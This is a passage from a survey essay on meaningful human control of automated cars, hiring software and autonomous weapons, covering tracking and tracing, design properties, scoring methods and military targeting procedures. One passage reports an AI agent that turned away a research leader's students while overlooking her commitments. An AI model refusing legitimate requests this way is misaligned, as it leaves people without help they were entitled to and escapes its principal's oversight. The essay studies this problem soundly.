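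Many participants reasoned that Robyn had accepted the job of supervising when she chose to buy or drive such a car. That traces her responsibility back to a choice, but it matters what she understood when she made it. People's attention drifts when they supervise a machine for long periods, and drivers may not know this. If the manufacturer's engineers know it but regard supervision as the driver's job, they are in the same position as the army's programmers, and the driver is in that of the commanders. In a focus group that Santoni de Sio and colleagues report, eleven Dutch driving examiners said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers understand the automated functions in the cars they buy.

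The study has limits. The stories described what Robyn was doing but didn't say outright that she couldn't avoid the crash, and 201 of the 250 people recruited had never or rarely driven a partially automated car. The researchers also didn't tell participants about the evidence on attention, which might have changed their answers. Still, an inspector can't conclude that a system meets the tracing condition just because everyone agrees on whom to blame.

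### Four properties that designers can aim for

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build from, so in *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties a system should have. One of their two main examples is hiring software that scores recorded video interviews based on applicants' facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. Its makers trained it on interviews with current employees and those employees' annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

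The first property is an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Engineers already define the conditions in which an automated car can function, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to also define where a system *ought* to operate, and to keep it there. A hammer can injure a person, but no one should use it that way. Likewise, an employer might decide that the software may not score applicants whose disability affects their face or voice, even though it would be able to score them.

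The second is that the humans and the software have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's abilities. A driver is in danger if she believes the car is steering when its software has handed the steering to her. In hiring, the applicant, the employer and the software may each use a different definition of "creativity".

The third is that the relevant people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on automation, which can be written as:

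responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. A manager who signs whatever list the hiring software produces has final authority over it, but if she never assesses the applicants herself, she lacks the ability to use that authority well. The junior engineer who can't delay a launch has the ability but not the authority, so she can't supply the control that the car lacks.

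The fourth is an explicit link between what the software does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The link has to work in both directions. When the employer sets the pass mark, she should know that she will be partly responsible for the resulting rejections. When someone asks why an applicant failed, it should be easy to find out who set that mark and who decided to train the software on current staff. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. They want designers to record all relevant decisions so that others can inspect the links.

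A record of decisions is valuable, but it can't show that the person who made them understood them. It may prove when a manager set the pass mark, but an inspector would still have to ask her whether she knew how many older applicants it would exclude.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think that a system completely lacking any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control. Having all four doesn't guarantee control. Each property comes in degrees, and they don't say how much of each is enough. They think people have to work that out for each setting.

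### Scoring an automated car

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, developed a more numerical approach, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain. It scores the tracing condition on a six-point scale for four aspects:

- A: the exertion of operational control
- B: the involvement of a human
- C: the human's ability to understand and use the system
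- D: the human's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it

Each person who might have control receives a score for each aspect from A to D. The method takes the highest score that anyone has for each aspect, and the lowest of these is the system's final score. This has an advantage over taking an average, because a strength in one aspect can't make up for a weakness in another. But the scores are subjective judgements.

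This example uses invented scores from 0 to 5 for a partially automated car. The driver accepts that she is responsible but doesn't know the car's limits. The engineer knows the limits but thinks supervising the car is the driver's responsibility.

| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Highest | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B: human involvement | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
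| C: understanding the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D: understanding one's responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The car scores 4 out of 5, although it is a clear example of the split between programmers and commanders. The method fails because it uses the engineer's score for understanding the car and the driver's score for accepting responsibility, as if both scores belonged to one person.

A small change would fix this. For C and D, the inspector could take the lower of each person's two scores, then use the highest of these. The driver gets 1 because she doesn't understand the car, and the engineer gets 1 because he doesn't accept responsibility, so the final score falls from 4 to 1. If the engineer came to see the crashes as partly his responsibility and his score for D rose to 4, the car would score 4 again, this time because one person meets both demands.

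### Recent work on cars and language models

Calvert's 2025 framework is meant for any autonomous system and draws on research on weapons, driving and healthcare. He criticises an earlier framework for weapons because it includes only the operator, although many other people influence what a weapon does. He also treats control as something people can improve while a system is in use. Designers and regulators can revise an automated car after its release, and drivers can get better at handling it through training and experience.

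*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* turns three of the four properties into statements that drivers can rate, such as "I felt responsible for the driving task". In the study, 24 people drove a simulated car that kept its own speed and helped to steer while overtaking slower traffic. The researchers warned them that the automation might detect objects wrongly and that they would have to intervene. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without any alarm. In one mode, the driver and the car both applied force to the steering wheel. In the other, the car gave up control whenever the driver's force on the wheel exceeded a low threshold.

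The more the driver and the car steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. Drivers commented that they felt less in control when the car resisted them, and that gentle guidance in the direction they already intended had a positive effect. The participants were all between 23 and 36 and came from one university's community, so the researchers present the results as preliminary evidence for their method.

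Other recent work on vehicles concentrates on tracking. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) bases its guidelines for how cars should behave in routine but ambiguous situations on that condition. Suryana and colleagues varied the reasons they gave to language models, but they likewise didn't test whether anyone understands the models or answers for them.

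The effect of explanation length on the tested models' decisions shows how hard it would be to find someone who both understands the system and answers for it. Suppose a carmaker builds a similar general-purpose model into its cars. The company that trained the model may know its weaknesses but regard overtaking as the carmaker's responsibility. The carmaker's engineers may accept responsibility for the car without suspecting that limiting the number of sentences in the model's explanation could affect whether the car overtakes. To both understand the system and answer for it, the engineers would have to run tests like these on the model they use, and repeat them whenever its supplier changes it.

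The AI agent that turned away a research leader's students raises the same problem in an office. She knows the students will hold her responsible for the refusals, but she may not know that the agent overlooks her longer-term commitments. The supplier may know this and assume she is monitoring the agent. If she received a weekly list of everyone the agent had refused, she would find this out in time to invite the students back.

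## Deciding whose reasons the system must follow

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, but people often want different things from the same system. When the AI agent turned students away, it acted on the research leader's wish to decline low-priority requests, but the students had good reasons to want a meeting. An inspector has to decide whose reasons count before judging whether the agent tracks the relevant ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave that decision open.

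### The commander and her unlawful weapon

A commander has an autonomous weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. She knows this but uses it anyway to gain a military advantage, and she succeeds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon satisfies both of their conditions. In their view, it satisfies tracing because she understands the weapon and is clearly culpable for the attack. It satisfies tracking because it responds to her reasons for deploying it and to the battlefield features she wants it to respond to, even though it doesn't respond to some important moral reasons or to much of its surroundings.

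This verdict is hard to reconcile with the condition, which requires a system to respond to the "human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". If civilians live next to the target, their lives are surely a relevant moral reason, and the weapon can't respond to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the commander's reasons as the relevant ones even though they call those reasons wrong.

In their defence, the only explicit limit they place on whose reasons count is that the reasons must be human, so a designer, a legislator or a commander could supply them. They also want to keep control separate from goodness. A getaway driver may have excellent control over his car, but that doesn't make the robbery acceptable. If a weapon were under control only when it did the right thing, we couldn't say that a commander used a weapon under her control to commit a crime.

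But they treat cars differently. They think an automated car should always obey society's traffic rules and sometimes follow the unwritten conventions of road users, but possibly not a driver's own peculiar interpretation of them. Suppose the getaway driver buys an automated car that can't recognise red lights, and he knows about the defect and finds it convenient. The car tracks the relevant reasons by the reasoning they apply to the commander, because it serves the person who deployed it, but not by the standard they apply to cars, because it can't follow the traffic rules. They need to explain this difference, since societies made the laws of war too, but they don't.

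Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control depends on norms. Anyone judging a system must decide whose reasons count, which of their reasons matter, and how reliably the system must respond to them. Two people could therefore accept the tracking condition, agree on every fact about a weapon, and still disagree about whether it meets the condition. An inspector should write these choices down before testing anything. Otherwise, a finding that the weapon "tracks human reasons" could mean either that it spares civilians or that it does whatever the commander wants.

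### Motives and good reasons

Part of the difficulty is that "reason" has two meanings and, as Veluwenkamp has pointed out, the tracking condition doesn't specify which one is meant. A *motivating reason* is a consideration for which someone acts. A *normative reason* is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action. In one of his examples, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. That is her motivating reason, but if it isn't going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella. People can also be right about the facts but wrong about what they justify, as when a manager knows that an applicant is pregnant and wrongly thinks this is a good reason to reject her.

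Researchers who apply the condition to cars and smart homes have often used "reasons" for anything that motivates behaviour, including intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake because the condition comes from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, on which someone with an irresistible addiction lacks control over taking the drug. Her behaviour responds to her motives, since she craves the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy the craving, but she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping, such as her health or her job. If responding to motives were enough for control, the theory would count her as in control. Veluwenkamp concludes that a system must track normative reasons.

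On this reading, the commander's weapon fails the tracking condition, because the presence of civilians counts against the attack whether or not she cares about them, and the weapon would attack anyway. This reading fits the wording of the condition better. Others can still rightly blame her even though the weapon was not under meaningful human control, because she knew what it would do and chose to use it.

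However, the normative reading can't require people to do the right thing in order to have control. Fischer and Ravizza want to blame people who act badly, so people who act badly must be able to have control. The man who went to the pub had control because he could have responded to his reason for finishing the report, even though he didn't. The commander probably had a similar ability, since she might have called off the attack if she had expected a court martial. If the system includes her, one could argue that it was able to respond to the reasons against attacking and that she failed to use this ability. That may be enough to blame her, but it is not enough to approve the weapon, because the people living near the target need a system that would actually hold fire.

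In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski gives an example in which following only normative reasons seems wrong. A gambling addict tells his automated car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. This is a terrible decision, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. Yet a car should refuse if its passenger wants to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. Kozlovski suggests that a moral operational design domain, the explicit limit on where a system ought to operate, could help. Designers could forbid the car to drive on lawns except in an emergency, and prevent it from judging where passengers want to go.

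Veluwenkamp could reply that there is a normative reason to respect a passenger's choices, even bad ones like gambling. The car should drive him to the casino because he is entitled to decide where he goes. This seems right, and it also explains why the car shouldn't destroy the flower bed, which isn't his. But then what people want affects what a system has good reason to do, and designers still have to decide how much.

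Designers also have no direct access to normative reasons, so anyone who builds a system to follow good reasons has to build in somebody's beliefs about what those reasons are. Choosing whose beliefs to build in is much the same problem as choosing whose reasons to follow. Suppose the commander believes that a building is a barracks, but the weapon's software classifies it as a school. If the weapon holds fire, it acts on the judgement of the people who trained the software, and they may be wrong.

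### Reasons that everyone shares

Some advocates of the account hope that tracking will also show who is responsible. In their view, if a car follows the driver's reasons, she controls it and should answer for it. Veluwenkamp argues that this doesn't work if all reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning the same for everyone.

A reason is *agent-relative* if it depends on who has it. If a man should visit a woman in hospital because she is his mother, this gives a stranger no reason to go. But if he should visit because it would make her happy, the reason is *agent-neutral*, since anyone who could make her equally happy has the same reason. Classical utilitarians hold that the morally right action is the one that produces the most happiness, so they think all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

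The argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in doing this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't play this role.

If these premises are true, the account is incompatible with classical utilitarianism and with any other theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral. To see why the third premise is plausible, suppose a car swerves to avoid a child and hits a parked van. If the child's safety was equally a reason for the driver, the engineers and the regulator, we can't single out any of them by knowing that the car followed this reason.

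Non-utilitarians can take this seriously too, because many of them also think that some reasons apply to everyone. Advocates of the account could return to motives, which always belong to a particular person, but they would lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. They could also deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but then anyone who thinks otherwise would have to reject their account. Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the second premise. On his view, tracking only requires the system to respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and tracing alone identifies the people who are in control and responsible.

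An inspector who adopts this view asks whether the weapon responds to the good reasons for and against attacking, and finds that it doesn't. She then asks who understood the weapon and should answer for it, and concludes that it is the commander. She doesn't have to decide whether the commander or the legislators are the "relevant agents" for tracking. This is the clearest way to handle the example, but it would let a system pass even if its behaviour didn't depend on anything the responsible person wanted, which makes it less obvious why that person is the one in control.

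### Ordering reasons by distance

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio instead try to order the many reasons that bear on a system. They start from the psychologist John Michon's 1985 model of driving. A driver plans the trip at the *strategic* level, chooses manoeuvres such as overtaking at the *tactical* level, and steers, brakes and accelerates at the *operational* level. Decisions at the higher levels constrain those at the lower ones. A partly automated car might take over the steering and the manoeuvres and leave the planning to her.

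As an account of control, this would require very little. A passenger who told a car to take her home would control it as long as it headed for her house, even if it drove in a way she didn't understand and would never have accepted. Software can also perform tasks at any of Michon's levels, so the model doesn't distinguish control by a machine from control by a person, who, unlike a machine, can answer for a crash.

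Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore add ideas from the philosophy of action. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished between doing something intentionally, such as opening a door, doing something with a further intention, such as entering a flat to steal, and intending to do something later, such as going to the cinema tonight. So intentions can be nearer to or further from the behaviour they explain. Michael Bratman later described how intentions about the future form parts of larger plans, which help people coordinate their activities over time and with each other. Philosophers call an intention about what to do now *proximal* and one about the future *distal*. Laws and social norms can be more distant still, because they shape the plans people make.

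The result is a *proximity scale*, which orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. In their example, a car steers right. The driver may want it to do so because she intends to leave the motorway, which is part of her plan to go home, and she wants to be home early so that she is rested and does her job well the next day. All of these reasons explain the same turn of the wheel. The table adds Michon's levels and a traffic rule:

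| Distance from the car's behaviour | Reason | Who typically has it | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | To steer right now | Driver | Operational |
| Near | To leave the motorway | Driver | Tactical |
| Further | To get home and go to bed early | Driver | Strategic |
| Furthest | To keep traffic safe, as the law requires | Legislators and society | None |

How near a reason is to the car's behaviour depends on time and complexity. Distant reasons usually come earlier and are more complex, and they affect the car only through nearer ones. For example, a plan to go home has to become a series of turns. Only the order of the reasons matters, not how long the system takes to respond. A rover on Mars may respond about 14 minutes after someone on Earth steers it, but her intention to turn is still nearer to the rover's behaviour than her plan to explore a crater.

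### What the scale settles

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car responded to his nearest intentions, since it would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake. But he also intended to reach his destination safely, and the car responded badly to that intention. It didn't detect the lorry or that he was unready to take over. If it had detected that he was unready, it could have slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

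They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more meaningful control. A better brake pedal wouldn't have helped a driver who wasn't watching, but a more capable car could have carried out his plan to arrive alive. The scale is useful because it makes designers consider reasons a driver doesn't express at the wheel and the reasons of people outside the car.

It doesn't tell designers which reason should win when two of them conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple rule as an illustration, which Kozlovski also discusses:

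1. Respond to a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that step 1 allows, respond to the nearest.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the rule with two stories. Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives herself home through thick fog. She intends to drive straight on, which would take her into a wrecked car. That intention conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car steers around the wreck. John reaches the same place on autopilot and would rather not stop. His car overrides him and pulls over, because the legal duty to help is a more distant reason than his plan to go home. A voice then tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio aren't recommending this particular car, and they note that a different rule could give drivers more freedom.

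Taken literally, the rule can give absurd results because a more distant reason isn't always a more important one. Suppose a driver brakes for a cyclist, and the delay makes her late to bed. Her intention to brake conflicts with her more distant aim of being rested for work, so under step 1 the car shouldn't respond to the brake. Designers would add that a cyclist's safety matters more than a driver's sleep, but they can't derive that judgement about importance from the order of the reasons.

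The commander's weapon shows the same limit. Her intention to launch it is near, her aim of gaining an advantage is further away, and the laws of war are further still. The weapon fails under a rule that favours distant reasons, because it can't refuse to carry out an unlawful attack, but it passes under a rule that favours the user's reasons. The scale makes clear how the two rules differ, but somebody still has to choose between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept this, and say that reasonable people and policymakers may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

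### When the reasons favour neither option

Sometimes the disagreement remains even after everyone has considered all the relevant reasons, as with the two patients who needed the last bed. Kozlovski thinks such cases are common and borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist, and neither is better for her.

It is tempting to call this a tie, but even a small advantage would break a tie. Let L be the career in law, L+ the same career with a slightly higher salary, and C the career in music. A standard argument then runs:

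- L+ is better than L.
- If L and C were exactly equally good, L+ would also be better than C.
- A slightly higher salary needn't make law the better choice, so L+ is not better than C.
- Therefore, L and C are not exactly equally good, even though neither is better than the other.

Kozlovski calls such a case *reasons underdetermination*. Some philosophers reply that one career is better but we can't know which, or that "better" is too vague to give an answer. These views leave an inspector in much the same position, because she has no correct answer to compare with the software's choice.

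Tracking then has no single target. Considering only normative reasons doesn't help, because those reasons don't settle the matter. Designers can use a moral operational design domain to exclude some options, but more than one may remain.

To show why the proximity scale doesn't help either, Kozlovski imagines soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. Their officer could negotiate with them or punish them, and has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Software could calculate a best response only if someone gave each of these reasons an exact value. Kozlovski considers assigning such values absurd because the reasons may have no common unit of measurement.

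This objection is partly misplaced, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio care only about the order of the reasons, which doesn't require exact values. But the order doesn't solve the officer's problem, because justice and deterrence may be equally distant from his decision, and even if one were further away, that wouldn't make it weightier.

Underdetermined choices can also hide a bias. Suppose hiring software considers 20 pairs of applicants, each consisting of a man and a woman with such different strengths that neither is the better candidate. It chooses the man every time. An inspector who checked each choice separately would find them all defensible. But if the software had picked at random from each pair, the chance of its choosing 20 men would be about one in a million. The inspector should therefore also look for patterns across such cases.

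### Explaining a choice that could have gone the other way

Tracing also becomes harder, because someone who answers for a system often has to explain what it did. Kozlovski describes an AI meal planner that recommends a banana instead of a pear because the banana is creamy. The user asks whether creaminess is better than sweetness, or soft fruit better than crunchy fruit. The planner answers no to both and says it chose the banana simply because it is creamy. This explanation may be accurate, but it doesn't tell the user why the planner didn't choose the pear.

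A dessert recommendation needs little explanation, but a doctor may have to tell a patient why software recommended giving an organ to someone else. "She is younger than you" is a poor answer if the software also factored in the patient's three small children.

How much this matters depends on what we want from the doctor. If we want to know whether to blame her, it may be enough that the software didn't use any bad reasons, such as the patients' wealth. If she has to justify the recommendation to the patient, she needs to know which trade-offs the designers built in. If the decision is to be her own, it has to reflect her judgement of what matters, and it doesn't if she approves a ranking without knowing the values behind it. Kozlovski adds that she may be reluctant to challenge the software when both options are reasonable, because she can't point to a mistake.

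A doctor deciding without software might face the same hard choice, but she could tell the patient that both people had strong claims and that she gave more weight to how long each had waited. The patient might disagree, but would at least have an explanation from the person who made the choice.

### Possible remedies

Kozlovski outlines several remedies but leaves developing them to future research. The simplest is for software to detect these cases and pass them to a person. Some theorists would have the software make no recommendation in them. If such cases are common, however, the software will save little work. Detecting them is also difficult, because designers have to distinguish cases where the reasons don't settle the matter from cases where the software lacks information. For example, if a blood test is missing, the doctor should order it before weighing the patients' claims.

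Another remedy, *precisification*, is to choose a more exact version of the standard. "Balder" could mean having fewer hairs or having a larger bare patch, and choosing one definition may settle which of two men is balder. A hospital could define "greatest need" as the shortest expected survival without a transplant. The software would then have a single target, and the doctor could explain the result. But the hospital could have chosen another, equally legitimate definition, so patients should be able to find out who chose this one.

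The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes *commitment* instead. She thinks that two options can be "on a par" without being equal, and that a person can then give herself a new reason to choose one of them by committing to it. If the student commits to music, she then has most reason to become a clarinettist. Careers software should therefore show her both options and help her pursue the one she chooses. Good reasons still rule out careers that would clearly be worse for her. A system that tracked only the normative reasons that existed before she chose would miss the reason she created by committing.

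Commitment works less well for deciding who gets the organ. Neither patient can settle the question by committing to their own survival, and if each doctor followed a personal commitment, the patient's survival would depend on which doctor was on duty. This is a good reason to prefer a public rule for organs, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

Kozlovski also considers accounts of control that don't centre on reasons. These accounts might work for tracing when nobody needs to understand a system's reasoning closely. But a doctor who has to explain a recommendation does need that understanding, and it is hard to see how tracking could work without reasons.

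## Checking control through supervision, rules and planning before use

A doctor who can't explain a software recommendation may still have decided which patients the software may assess and who reviews its results each month. On some accounts, people control a system through decisions like these. Supervisors and planners may finish this work before the system runs, so an inspector has to examine the orders they gave and the limits they set, as well as the machine.

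### Humans as supervisors

In 2018 the philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed thinking of people as supervisors of autonomous systems. He drew on theories of collaborative agency, which deal with agents who act together. Their roles can be very unequal. In a driving lesson, for example, the learner steers and brakes, but the instructor chooses the route, watches the road and decides when the lesson ends. If the instructor takes a complete beginner onto a motorway and they crash, we hold her responsible, even though the learner was driving.

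If an automated car takes the learner's place, the supervisor needn't sit inside it. An engineer who monitors a thousand cars and can withdraw a faulty update is supervising them, even though she couldn't stop one of them from hitting a cyclist.

The supervisory view and the reason-responsiveness account both allow that someone can still be responsible when a machine settles the details of what happens. Supervision also requires a relationship with the system that continues after it goes into use. A designer could meet the tracing condition by understanding a car and accepting that she will answer for it, but she would not be supervising it if she never looked at its crash records.

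But a supervisor also has to know what to watch for, and the tracking condition helps with that. A diligent engineer who checks only whether passengers arrive on time could miss that the cars pass too close to cyclists. Calling someone a supervisor is also weak evidence that they have control, since a driver who must watch an automated car for hours is a supervisor too, and her attention drifts.

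### NATO's targeting procedure

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that the law of war requires attacks to have lawful effects. It doesn't require the weapon itself to tell civilians from soldiers or judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, so he thinks critics who ask whether autonomous weapons can do these things expect too much of the machine. People can often achieve lawful effects with a limited weapon, he says, by choosing carefully where and when to use it.

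His example is the procedure that NATO follows before an attack. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, first sets strategic goals and approves broad sets of targets, such as military supply depots. A commander and the commander's staff then work through six phases:

| Phase | What people do | How this restricts the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyse the goals | Turn the commander's goals into concrete tasks and effects | Only military targets may be marked for destruction |
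| 2. Develop targets | Gather intelligence, check that each target is lawful, then nominate and rank the targets | Where several targets offer a similar advantage, planners must choose the one that endangers civilians least |
| 3. Analyse capabilities | Compare the available weapons and non-violent means | Planners reject means that would cause excessive harm to civilians |
| 4. Assign capabilities | Match a weapon and a unit to the target | The commander can impose stricter limits on a unit that may not be able to comply with the rules |
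| 5. Plan and carry out the mission | Repeat the earlier steps in more detail, then attack | The unit must cancel if the target turns out to be unlawful |
| 6. Assess the results | Compare the effects with the goals | The findings inform any decision to attack again |

Phase 5 contains what Roorda calls the central decision, the last moment at which a human can influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, it comes when he pulls the trigger. For a cruise missile that its crew can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a weapon that searches an area for tanks and fires when it finds one, it comes at launch, possibly long before the first shot.

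The person who makes this decision has to know at least five things:

1. the situation at that moment
2. how the weapon will function and what effects it will have
3. how the situation might change before those effects occur
4. how accurate the intelligence is
5. what the law and the mission's orders require

If she isn't convinced that the effects will be lawful, she must postpone or cancel the attack. She can also reduce the uncertainty by shrinking the search area, shortening the mission, or choosing targets that don't resemble anything civilian nearby.

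Roorda notices a paradox. A sophisticated weapon could in principle handle more complex missions than a simple one, but a commander may restrict it more tightly because she can't predict how it would respond. He claims only that armies can use such weapons lawfully in many situations, and he accepts that following the procedure doesn't guarantee lawful conduct.

### Whether following the procedure is enough

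Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require someone to be near the weapon when it fires. They also think rules and social practices help establish who is in control, because a person's duties affect what others can rightly hold her responsible for.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven read Roorda as arguing that there is no gap in responsibility, because either the commander follows the procedure and the weapon operates only where it behaves as she intends, or she uses it somewhere else and is culpable. They object that he assumes current practices will be enough for any future weapon. They doubt that commanders currently meet either demand of the tracing condition, since official procedures can require a commander to assess a complicated weapon without making her able to do it.

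Suppose a report states that a weapon distinguishes tanks from lorries 99% of the time. Every office signs the plan, and the commander launches the weapon in snow. Her paperwork is complete, but she doesn't understand what the weapon will do, because nobody has told her that all the tests took place in a desert. She may not be culpable, because NATO's doctrine judges people by the precautions that were reasonably feasible at the time.

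Roorda could reply that the commander didn't really follow the procedure. The second item on his list is knowledge of how the weapon will function, and he says commanders should be reasonably familiar with how it would respond to different situations. This is a fair reply, but it means an inspector can't establish control by checking that every phase has a signature. The inspector has to find out what the commander knew, as the tracing condition requires. There is also pressure to skip this step because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, the military advantage of speed may influence how much human judgement an army considers acceptable.

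Roorda's argument depends on people doing the planning. He calls it disturbing but unrealistic that machines might take over the whole process, from setting goals to deciding when to launch. A partial takeover is easier to imagine. If software proposes the targets, estimates the harm to civilians and recommends the weapon, staff could complete all six phases while using little judgement in any of them.

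### Control spread across an organisation

In *Autonomous weapons*, Ekelhof (2018) follows a routine mission to see where human control lies, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. In her example, an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. He receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended weapon, the points to aim at and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target.

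The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. He can't see the compound through the clouds, and in these circumstances he typically doesn't try to confirm it by sight. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, he presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. He doesn't gather intelligence about the target or analyse whether the attack is lawful.

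The pilot flies the aircraft and releases the bomb himself, yet he looks rather like Article 36's button-presser. Ekelhof says one could also argue the opposite, because the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target and may have enough information to think it lawful. She thinks this is the wrong question and that we should ask whether the military organisation ensures control over the critical decisions, because many people make them at different times, often before anyone has chosen a weapon. She calls this *distributed control*. Her later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

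Her example shows that checking only the operator would miss most of the people who matter, but not that the mission is under adequate control. Someone who shares Asaro's view could accept every detail and conclude that armies should stop bombing targets that pilots can't see. But a team that studied the compound for days may have made a better decision than a pilot could in a few seconds over the target.

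Distributed control can fail even when everyone does their job, because information may not reach the person who can act on it. Suppose a family takes shelter in the compound an hour before the attack. The pilot can't see them. An analyst might spot them on a drone's video but not know that an aircraft is already on its way, so the attack goes ahead and kills them.

An inspector can run a drill to test whether an organisation can correct a targeting decision in time. She gives an analyst a report that an approved target has become unlawful, then measures how long a cancellation order takes to reach the pilot. If it takes 40 minutes and the flight lasts 30, the order arrives too late, however carefully the organisation made the original decision.

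### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that planning alone is too permissive, and they criticise the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise control at the planning stage. They accept that this approach has some use against targets known in advance, such as Ekelhof's compound, but they argue that it helps little with targets that appear during a mission and leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch. At that point the state still has a duty of care towards civilians, but its agents can no longer influence what happens to them.

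They also reject a single strict rule for all weapons, because it would ban defences against incoming shells and missiles, and few people object to these defences. Their model uses a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels, which run from a person selecting each target (level 1) to a weapon attacking without further human involvement (level 5).

By default, every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2, where a person chooses the targets. States could agree on exceptions by writing "bridge rules", which connect the general principles to particular weapons and uses. The "if" part of each rule describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part states the level of control required. Both the default and the exceptions are meant to preserve the three human roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini consider essential.

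One of their rules requires level 4 for a weapon whose only function is to defend against objects and which operates in a sufficiently structured setting. At this level, a person must supervise the weapon's choice of targets and be able to override it.

Suppose an army wants an automatic gun to shoot down mortar shells above its base. The gun attacks only shells, so it meets the "what" condition. The army has closed the airspace over the base to all aircraft, so it probably meets the "where" condition too. The gun follows simple programmed rules and doesn't learn, so nothing about how it works calls for more control. The rule permits level 4. If the details change, so does the answer:

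| Change | Control required |
|---|---|
| Civilian aircraft start to use the airspace | The exception no longer applies, so level 1 or 2 |
| The army uses the gun against people in an empty desert | Level 3, where someone approves each target and can check whether a person is surrendering or wounded |
| The army uses it against people near a village | Level 1 or 2 |
| New software selects targets by patterns it has learned | A reason to return to level 1 or 2, because the gun is harder to predict |

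The first change would make the gun almost useless, since nobody can select each shell by hand in the few seconds before it lands. The army would have to close the airspace again or find another defence. This is a drawback of the model, but the model also requires the army to deal with the danger to aircraft before switching the gun on.

The supervisor may not have time to stop a particular shot at level 4 either. Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that supervision of very fast weapons can be an illusion. So the gun is acceptable mainly because only shells should be in that airspace. The supervisor is still useful because she can switch the gun off ten minutes before a rescue helicopter arrives.

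The model gives much of the control to the states that negotiate the exceptions, which prevents an army from writing a convenient rule for itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini point to an American directive that restricted autonomous weapons but let senior officials override the limits. However, nothing becomes an exception until states agree, and judging by the talks in Geneva, that could take a long time. Until then, even the gun in its closed airspace would have to operate at level 1 or 2.

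The International Committee of the Red Cross has instead proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and allowing others under strict conditions, including human supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer to forbid whatever states haven't expressly allowed, because specific prohibitions might not cover a new weapon that nobody foresaw.

### Limits set before launch

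The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can have meaningful control even over a weapon that nobody can reach once it is running. He thinks a demand for direct control over each attack amounts to a disguised ban. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that people need to be only in the policy loop. Roff, who co-wrote an early briefing on meaningful human control, takes a similar view. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she describes human control as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

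Wood's main example is a weapon that hunts tanks using radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. The people who deploy it can restrict it in several ways:

- Its equipment limits what it can do. With a range of five miles, it can't attack a city fifty miles away.
- They can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working.
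- They can require several sensors to agree before it attacks, add a camera, or give it a list of markings that it must never strike.

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* also includes control over the context as one of its five components, alongside awareness, the choice of weapon, predictability and accountability. It argues that controlling the context makes a weapon more predictable.

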